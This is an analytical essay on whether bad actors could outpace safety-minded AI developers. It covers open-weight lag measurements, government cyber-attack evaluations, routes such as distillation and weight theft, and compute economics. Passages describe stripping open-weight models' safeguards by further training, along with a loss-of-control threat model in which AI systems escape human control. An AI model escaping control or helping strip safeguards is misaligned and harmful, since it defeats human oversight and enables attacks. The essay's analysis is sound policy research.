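# Could Bad Actors End Up with Stronger AI than Safety-Minded Developers?

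## What does the capability-gap argument say?

The capability-gap argument is that developers who take safety seriously must not fall behind, because others would then have the stronger AI and security would suffer. AI companies use it to explain why they build a technology they call dangerous. It also comes up in debates about chip exports, and about whether a company or country should ever slow down without an agreement that its rivals will too (a unilateral slowdown).

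Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made the argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong protections, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. This is a separate worry because, on this view, a careful company needs to be at the front to study the systems that matter. Anthropic used the passage to explain why it would no longer promise certain precautions regardless of what its rivals did. It added that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The same wording appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

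### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs all of these:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whoever abstains.
2. If careful developers slow down, others will pass them or close the gap.
3. Those others are more dangerous, because they intend harm or because they take too little care.
4. Holding the stronger model decides security outcomes.
5. Staying ahead does not itself create more danger than it prevents.

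In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses "powerful AI" to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and can be run by its owner in millions of copies. He calls humanity's passage into a world with such AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Anthropic's own bet starts from the same premise. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its models should behave, the company reasons that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

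Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, disputes the "regardless" in premise 1, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because technologies follow money and regulation changes what earns money. This objection is weaker against a company deciding alone, because a law binds every developer in its reach, whereas one company's abstention binds only that company. Karpf could be right that laws can affect the arrival of powerful AI, and Anthropic could still be right that its own abstention would not. The objection is stronger against governments, since a legislature that treats the arrival of powerful AI as fixed ignores its own power to affect it.

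Premise 1 must also claim that a careful developer's absence would hardly delay a given system's arrival. It is easy to believe that somebody will build the system eventually, but that supports very little. The length of the delay depends on how the followers make progress. The leader's pause would not slow followers who rely on their own research and computing power, but it would slow those who advance largely by copying the leader, and that would weaken both premise 1 and premise 2.

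Premise 2 covers two different outcomes, a rival narrowing the gap and a rival overtaking the leader. A rival that goes from twelve months behind to six has halved the gap but is still behind. Whether that is a disaster depends on what the leader was using the lost six months of lead for.

Some people doubt premise 5 even though they accept most of the others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic had looked for a middle way. By September 2026 he had concluded that this was also too fast, and that developers must slow how quickly they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a simple rule of staying ahead. It fits a more qualified rule, under which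 a lead is worth having until the speed needed to hold it becomes more dangerous than losing it. Nobody has a good way to measure what that speed is.

### Companies, countries and criminals

People make the argument about three different contests, often within one paragraph.

Anthropic's policy contains the company version of the argument, in which careful companies compete with careless ones. The fear is that the firm with the loosest safeguards will sell, publish or internally use the strongest model.

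In the country version of the argument, one state or alliance competes with another. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries, chiefly China. In a January 2026 warning covered in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called China the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI.

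In the criminal version, defenders such as banks, hospitals and software companies face thieves or terrorists. These attackers use models that others publish, rent out or fail to guard, and rarely train large ones of their own.

Confusing competition between companies with competition between countries can make a weak inference look strong. If Anthropic alone stopped work tomorrow, the most obvious beneficiary would be OpenAI, its main American competitor. Anthropic's exit would not by itself put an authoritarian government in first place. Amodei's sentence about authoritarian powers works if it describes all developers in the democracies stopping together. It gives a single company a reason to continue only if that company's exit would make its country lose the lead.

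Whether the stronger model decides the outcome, as premise 4 claims, depends on the kind of contest. The premise holds when two armies both use AI to plan operations and design weapons, because the result depends on each side's ability relative to the other. If Amodei's comparison is anywhere near right, the side three years behind loses. The premise fails when a gang tries to lock up a hospital's files for ransom and the hospital runs old software, even if the gap between the models is the same size. The gang needs a model just good enough to find one way in, and a far better model in a company's data center doesn't help the hospital unless somebody uses it to find the same hole first and the hospital then installs the repair.

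### Frontier, closed and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary now, but it is no less able to do harm.

Which model counts as "most capable" also depends on the measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits that none would cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers teach a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, so two models with equal loss can differ a good deal in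 what they can do. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. For security, comparing models on specific abilities, such as breaking into computers or designing a pathogen, is more useful than comparing them on any general score.

Who can use a model depends on what its developer does with the weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, code and training data anyone may download and use without restriction. The distinction that matters for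 the capability-gap argument falls in the middle of this range, between closed and open-weight models. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host, which can watch for abuse and cut a user off. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model.

Developers can't take back a model once they have published its weights. Bengio and colleagues explain that websites hosting a model can take it down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can get a copy from anyone who saved it. If researchers find a dangerous flaw after release, the developer of a closed model can fix it for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can't repair the copies on other people's machines and can only offer a new version and hope that people switch. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily, by training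 it further on harmful examples until it stops refusing or by deleting the code that filters its answers.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let people without that much money study models, adapt them to neglected languages, and keep sensitive data on their own computers. People usually judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. This test is sensible for a single decision, but Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

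Developers of closed models reason in a similar way about themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defines "marginal risk analysis" as arguing that the risks from a company's own systems are relatively lower, given the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. This is close to the capability-gap argument. Its weakness is that every developer can use it, so each one's contribution looks small beside the others' while the total risk keeps rising. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by committing the company to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its share of the total is limited.

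### Who counts as "good" or "bad"?

Premise 3 can be made true by definition if one side is simply called good and the other bad. These labels conflate intent (what someone wants to do with AI), care (what they will give up to reduce harm) and accountability (whether anyone else can stop them or make them answer for damage).

From here on, "bad actor" means a person, group or state agency that would use AI to cause serious harm. A careless developer doesn't intend harm but still releases or uses strong models with weak safeguards. A safety-minded developer makes real sacrifices to reduce the harm its models could do. The first label depends on intent, but the other two describe conduct, so a company can earn one and later lose it. Outsiders will often dispute whether a company deserves its label, because there is no agreed standard of care. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very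 different ideas of good risk assessment and mitigation.

Critics of the leading companies press hardest on accountability. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting him set the pace of AI, especially because Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei concedes much of this. In the January warning that Axios covered, he placed AI companies in the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and in his policy essay he doubts that AI can safely be entrusted fully to either companies or governments. A company's commercial interest in the argument is a reason to want evidence from people who don't share that interest, but it doesn't make the argument false.

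The country version of the argument relies too much on the label "authoritarian". The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* disputes Amodei's reasons for fearing Chinese leadership in AI. It argues that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people, and that Amodei himself names the Chinese people as the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression, so the label doesn't show that the state threatens anyone else. The logic is right, and it means that premise 3 needs evidence about how governments behave abroad. But the people inside the country would still suffer from better surveillance tools, whether or not their government ever attacked a neighbor. A democratic constitution doesn't settle whether a government is dangerous either, and several of Amodei's proposals would restrain the American government, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons at home.

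### Misuse and loss of control

The danger discussed so far is misuse, in which somebody deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: the system has the abilities to undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Loss of control and misuse can also overlap, since a person could instruct a system to escape control.

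A lead protects against misuse more than against loss of control. Misuse depends on who has the model, so while the developer of the strongest system keeps it closed and well guarded, attackers have to use a weaker one. That protection lasts roughly as long as the lead. The leader's good intentions help much less against loss of control, because the danger comes from the system itself, and the leader is the first to build it. Amodei (2026) makes a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that misuse depends on the safeguards that developers install and test, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back.

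A lead can still help with loss of control if the developer uses some of that time for safety work instead of going faster. Say a developer is six months ahead and needs four months to establish that its next model is safe. It can stop for those four months and remain in front. If the work takes nine months, the lead runs out before the developer knows whether the model is safe. Anthropic has made a conditional promise along these lines. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes that its lead is significant.

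### What would test each premise

Premise 1 is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway. Testing it requires counting the developers with the money, chips and skill to do so, and looking at cases where governments succeeded or failed in holding back a technology that others wanted. Statements that AI is inevitable don't help, especially when they come from people who are building it.

Premise 2 is the one that measurement can test most fully. Researchers can measure how long rival developers take to match the ability of the leader's models. Tracking this lag over time shows whether rivals are catching up, but not what they would do if the leader stopped. The best evidence for that is a record of what rivals did during an actual slowdown.

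The evidence for premise 3 is conduct, meaning what a developer tested before release, how quickly outsiders removed its safeguards, and which groups and governments investigators have tied to real attacks. Nationality and mission statements are poor evidence for it.

Premise 4 needs separate evidence for each contest. The criminal version needs incident records, and experiments in which attackers with weaker models face defenders with stronger ones. The country version needs evidence on whether better models have changed what armed forces can do in practice, which is much harder for outsiders to observe.

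Premise 5 is the hardest to test because it requires a comparison with how things would have gone otherwise, and nobody can rerun the race. Mathematical models of races can show under what conditions competition makes developers cut corners. Past arms races can show how often rivals misjudged who was ahead. The most direct evidence would be internal company records of safety tests that staff shortened or skipped because a competitor was about to release a model.

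## How far behind the leading models are the ones anyone can download?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed models that companies had released. Estimates range from about two to ten months, depending on what researchers test and how they calculate the gap.

Researchers measure the lag by finding the first closed model that reached an open-weight model's score on some test and counting the days between the two releases. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. The lag is shortest on release day and grows daily until a better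 open-weight model comes out, so by December 3 it had reached 93 days.

The method can only measure how long ago closed models were as capable as today's open-weight models. Nobody will know how long open-weight models take to match today's best closed model until they match it.

### Hacking

The most useful measurements for security come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the hacking skills of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

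AISI first gave the models 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest eight need someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. The lag was four months at all four levels of difficulty.

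AISI also ran long simulated attacks. In one, called "The Last Ones", a model starts with a foothold in a company's network and has to work through 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, a little less than seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, its internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

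The four-month end of that range has better support. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and because a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Seven months also understates how far the other open-weight model in the test, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, lags. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it, on narrow tasks. But it did worse in "The Last Ones" than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even when new.

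Other testers place open-weight models in a similar position. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but well short of the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months, using a hacking index from the research organization Epoch AI.

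Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the two governments' institutes, compared it with the best closed models of the day rather than looking for an older model that matched it. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten tries, while the two most reliable closed models finished six and seven times.

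A second test in the joint assessment used 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models were told about each flaw and had to build a working attack from it. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with credit for partial progress. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

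When its weights came out, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on the general index that Raschka used. Someone who knew only that figure would have expected it to be much closer at hacking than it was. But the one complete run of "The Last Ones" also matters, because an attacker who can try ten times needs to succeed only once.

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps, but by December one largely had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model equaled Anthropic's best model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Kimi's weights were released in November, about five months later,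 so AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the hacking ability available to anyone who downloads a model had increased.

Such a test can't support a much more precise claim than "comparably." On one of the networks, Kimi completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. A difference of one success in ten could easily be luck. Neither model finished the hardest network, so that result can't show which is better.

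Comparisons like these also leave out price. AISI gives each model the same number of tokens, but attackers are limited by money. At the prices advertised in July, a full-length run of "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. Extra tries help a great deal if the model can sometimes do a particular step, but not if it never can. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so AISI didn't have to remove any safeguards.

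### General ability

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score. In October 2025 it estimated that, on this score, open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months.

That is weak evidence that the gap widened, because four months is well within the earlier interval and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates. For the first, it averaged the delay over all the scores that open-weight models had reached. In 2026 it measured, for each day, how long ago a leading model had reached the level of that day's best open-weight model, which also counts the waiting time between releases.

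The rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up makes a bigger difference. Because model scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples, which is generous to open-weight models. If Epoch instead requires the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the lag for 2026 grows from four months to six.

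Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, shows how much the measured gap can depend on such choices. Epoch scored it at 128 and the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, and rated them as level. On Raschka's measure, the same Llama model was 71 days behind at release. DeepSeek-R1, which got far more attention for catching up, was 130 days behind.

Other general estimates are close to Epoch's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, based on other organizations' data, and says the gap had narrowed over the previous two years.

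### Why the estimates differ

If a test's questions are public, developers may train models on them, either on purpose or by failing to remove them from the training text. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 were roughly four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. These figures measure the time from when a closed model first passed each score to when an open-weight model did, with scores usually spaced five percentage points apart. Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that its own estimate of the average gap may therefore be too low.

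Training for the test probably doesn't explain all of that difference. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and run its model through an outside hosting company. If that company sets the model up badly, the model scores lower than it should. Nobody has worked out how much of the private-test gap comes from this. I still expect private tests to be the better guide to real work, since the model hasn't seen real tasks before either.

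The four-month lag on narrow hacking tasks is unlikely to be an illusion of this kind, because AISI keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret, which makes them hard to train for. If anything, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models. It did no special elicitation, which means adjusting a model's instructions, tools and settings to get the best out of it. A patient attacker could do this and could also train the model further, which the developer of a closed model can prevent.

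The gap also depends on the length of the task. The security firm Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 fell short less in basic knowledge than in keeping a long operation going and recovering from setbacks. Small weaknesses that would barely show on a test of single steps add up over a long attack. If an attack has 32 steps and any failure ends it, a model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes the attack 72% of the time, while one that succeeds 97% of the time completes it only 38% of the time.

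### Models that companies haven't released

These figures compare open-weight models with closed models that somebody outside the company can use, but companies also have models they haven't released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, for Axios) reported that both companies have internal models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, and some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

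The full lag between the best existing models and the ones anyone can download is therefore longer than the published lag. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the full lag is seven months. Nobody outside the companies knows how long they hold finished models before release. The phrase "far more powerful" doesn't specify how much, and the people who used it were mostly worried about safety, though they were also in a position to know.

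The published lag could become misleading. Mills describes a debate inside the leading companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If they did that, open-weight models would soon catch up with the last closed model on the market, and the measured lag would fall to zero even though the companies still had better models internally.

For a bank or hospital that gets no help from the unreleased models, however, the published lag may be a more accurate estimate of how much time it has.

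### A steady lag can hide a growing gap

The same lag in months can mean very different gaps in ability, depending on how fast models are improving. Suppose the length of the longest task the leading model can complete doubles every six months, and the best open-weight model is six months behind. When the leading model can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, the open-weight model can do 8-hour tasks. If the doubling time falls to three months while the lag stays at six, the open-weight model is two doublings behind, and can do only 4-hour tasks when the leading model can do 16-hour ones.

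The leader's advantage equals 2^(lag ÷ doubling time). Mozilla's figures fit this formula, since a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models give a 1.74-fold advantage.

AISI found that the hacking lag shrank, but its estimates suggest that the gap in ability grew slightly because leading models were improving faster. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The midpoint of its range for the lag fell by nearly a third, from eight months in 2025 to five and a half in 2026. At those midpoints and doubling times, leading models could complete hacking tasks twice as long as downloadable models could in 2025, and about 2.25 times as long in 2026.

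But the newer estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, so progress may already have been that fast in 2025. In that case the advantage fell from about 3.3 times to 2.25, and open-weight models did narrow the gap. The data aren't enough to tell which reading is right. Both are rough, because they apply a trend from narrow tasks to a lag that comes partly from long attacks.

The lag could also change over time. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, finds that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But two fitted curves are weak support for that projection, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already beaten AISI's trend for closed models by a wide margin.

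The ratio matters most between armies, but for a hospital facing criminals, the lag in months and what the downloadable model can do in absolute terms matter more. Kimi K3.1 Pro can break into the same simulated networks no matter how much the closed models have improved since June.

### The United States and China

The leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, so people often assume that the lag of open-weight models is also China's lag. On December 3, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models on Raschka's measure, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Chinese developers were about three months ahead in open-weight models, mostly because the strongest American developers choose to keep their best models closed.

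The open-weight lag measures China's lag only if China's best models are also open-weight. For a while they seem to have been. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time. In Epoch's data from May 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which customers could use only through a service, scored 149.1. Each score is uncertain by several points, so this doesn't prove that Kimi was better, but it gives no sign of a stronger closed Chinese model on the market. On this evidence, the best Chinese models that the public could use were several months behind the best American ones.

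The figures don't show what Chinese companies or the Chinese state have and haven't released. The Axios report covers two American companies, and there is no comparable account from inside Moonshot or DeepSeek. Comparing Anthropic's internal models with Moonshot's published ones would exaggerate the American lead, because Moonshot also has its models for some time before it publishes the weights. It offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers of its own service in October and published the weights in November.

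The joint British and American test switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, but ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on. The practical difference between an American model and Kimi K3 is therefore smaller than the scores suggest for a user who wants help with an attack. The scores better reflect the difference for a government that can use its own companies' models without safeguards.

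China's lag of several months doesn't mean it would take the lead if American developers stopped. The Decoder linked Kimi K3's weak hacking results to an accusation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot had trained Kimi on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a practice called distillation. The more Chinese developers depend on such copying, the more a pause by the leaders would slow them too.

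## Could criminals, hostile states or careless developers overtake the leaders?

Many dangerous actors can reach the level the leaders were at some months ago, but very few could get ahead of them. To overtake a leader, a follower needs a better model than any the leader has, including unreleased ones.

A developer that is six months behind the leader and moves at the same speed stays six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in six months and then passes it, unless the follower's progress depended on the leader's work.

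### Five routes to a strong model

Training a model from scratch is the only way for a follower to take the lead without using someone else's model. It is also the most expensive way, because the developer has to pay for many experiments to learn how to do the final training run well. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023.

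Downloading an open-weight model costs almost nothing, and in 2026 the best one was several months behind the leaders' models. A group could then train it further, spending its whole budget on a single skill, such as finding flaws in one type of industrial controller, and might beat the best general models at that skill. This would be a real but narrow lead, and a leading developer that noticed could train for the same skill.

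In distillation, a follower sends a very large number of prompts to a model it can query but not download, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This costs far less than discovering the same skills by trial and error. But the follower can't query a model that nobody sells, so distillation alone usually leaves its model short of the leaders' public ones. Leaders can also block accounts that send suspicious numbers of prompts. A distilled model can surpass the original if the follower trains it further, for instance on mathematics or programming tasks that a computer can mark, but this is original research and requires the chips and people to do it.

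Theft is a quicker way to catch up. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the same model that day, even if the developer never released it. Because a leading model's weights might fill a terabyte or more, a company can slow theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the computers that hold them. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte takes eleven and a half days, during which somebody may notice. The stolen copy only matches the developer's model, and it starts going out of date immediately. To get ahead, the thief also has to be able to train the next model.

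Stolen research methods could be worth more than stolen weights in the long run, since a better training method can improve every later model. They also take up much less data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of their value. Anthropic let the nonprofit's researchers see internal data, but before publication it removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that the information could speed up other AI developers. If a few pages of results could do that, one employee could do the same by describing them to an outsider.

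The last route is to misuse a hosted service. A criminal with a stolen credit card can start using the strongest model on the market within minutes. The model will refuse many requests, and the provider can close the account. The criminal also can't get ahead of the provider, which has the same model without the safeguards and often a better one that it hasn't released. But whenever a leader puts an improvement on sale, these customers get it on the same day as everyone else.

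### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

Training keeps getting cheaper, which is a common reason to expect followers to catch up. Training a program to label the pictures in a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to explain why falling costs spread capabilities without necessarily removing the leaders' advantage.

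They write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on computing power for training. The function f improves over time because a dollar buys more computation and better algorithms get more out of each computation. Through what they call an access effect, a fixed level of performance needs less money each year, so more people can afford it. Through a performance effect, a fixed amount of money also buys better performance each year. Because everyone gets both effects, the developer with the most money reaches each new ability first, and the others reach it later, when it has become cheap.

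So dangerous abilities should appear first in the biggest spenders' models and then spread. Pilz and his co-authors make an exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves them very little, and small developers have caught up.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast better algorithms are reducing the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. It places 179 models on one scale of ability, using results from 38 benchmarks, and compares each model's position with the computation used to train it. Its central estimate is that the computation needed falls about sixfold a year.

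Suppose that a training run costs $100 million today. If chip prices don't change, a developer could get the same result for about $17 million in one year and $3 million in two. Pilz and his co-authors cite evidence that the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, which would bring the two-year figure down to $1.4 million. With algorithms alone, the wait until somebody with a smaller budget can afford the run is

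years = ln(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ ln 6.

That gives 2.6 years for someone with $1 million and a little over five years for someone with $10,000. Meanwhile, after one year, the developer that still spends $100 million gets a model that would have cost $600 million to train with the old methods.

The exact dates are too uncertain to plan around. Ho and colleagues needed sets of models that differed only in size to separate the effect of algorithms from that of computing power. They had three such sets, each with four models from Meta's Llama series. Depending on the set, the yearly gain could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold. After two years, the $100 million run would cost $40,000 with a fiftyfold yearly gain and still $100 million with none.

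The sixfold figure also covers only the final training run, so it leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. And it rests on the assumption that algorithms help small and large runs equally, which many don't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and runs 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. To the extent that real methods behave like this, a criminal group with a small cluster gains less than the average suggests.

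According to the same data, a developer whose budget never grew would fall about five and a half months further behind the leaders every year. On Ho's scale, the leading models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Algorithms alone accounted for about 0.3 of that, so a developer with a flat budget would improve at little more than half the leaders' speed. Open-weight developers haven't fallen behind like that, presumably because their budgets have grown too and some of them copy other developers.

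### Do small developers ever converge with large ones?

The answer depends on what one measures. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compared a developer whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with one whose spending stays flat. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The flat spender's effective computing power still grows by some factor *a* each year, while the big spender's grows by a larger factor *b*. If both start from C, the gap in performance after *t* years is

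P(bᵗC) − P(aᵗC),

where P turns computing power into a score. They call a measure "meek" if this gap eventually shrinks to zero, after the saying that the meek shall inherit the earth, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

Any measure of performance with a ceiling is provably "meek", meaning that the gap between a big spender and a small one eventually shrinks towards zero. No model can score more than 100% on a test, for example, so the big spender gets close to the top early and has little room to improve while the small one catches up. Given a mild condition on its shape, a measure without a ceiling is meek only if it rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. That function rises by the same small amount each time computing power is squared, and few useful measures rise so slowly.

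Whether the gap between leaders and followers shrinks or grows often depends on how it is measured. Suppose a leading model makes an error on one step in 1,000 and a small developer's model on one in 100. Their accuracy on a single step differs by 0.9 percentage points. If both cut their error rates tenfold, the difference falls to 0.09 points, which hardly anyone would notice. But if the task is a long chain in which any error is fatal, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate. The leader goes from roughly 690 steps to 6,900, and the follower from 69 to 690. The leader can still complete ten times as many steps as the follower, but the difference in the number of steps has grown tenfold.

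The best chess programs keep getting stronger, but even a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so further gains stopped mattering long ago to anyone who only wants to beat humans. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some dangerous abilities are similar. Once a model can reliably help a user reproduce a known software flaw, or guide a novice through the hard steps of making a weapon, much of the harm is already possible and further improvement adds less. Other things an attacker might want, such as hitting more targets at once or adapting faster to a defender's response, have no obvious ceiling.

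In this model the small developer never passes the large one. It has less computing power in every year after the first, so it is behind or level on any measure that rises with computing power. Convergence can take a long time, and the gap usually widens before it narrows. Convergence also depends on the small developer continuing to learn about new methods. If the leaders keep their best algorithms secret, followers catch up more slowly, though Fogelson and colleagues still expect them to do so eventually as long as some progress is shared.

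### Using AI to speed up AI research

The leaders' newest advantage may be that their own models do a growing share of the research. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress. A better measure comes from METR's November study, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

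According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the researchers spent 11 weeks studying company data about released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. They tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

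The speedup is highly uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. An outsider who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that one big jump in April 2026 explained the whole speedup. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models rule out that reading. METR's researchers saw no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

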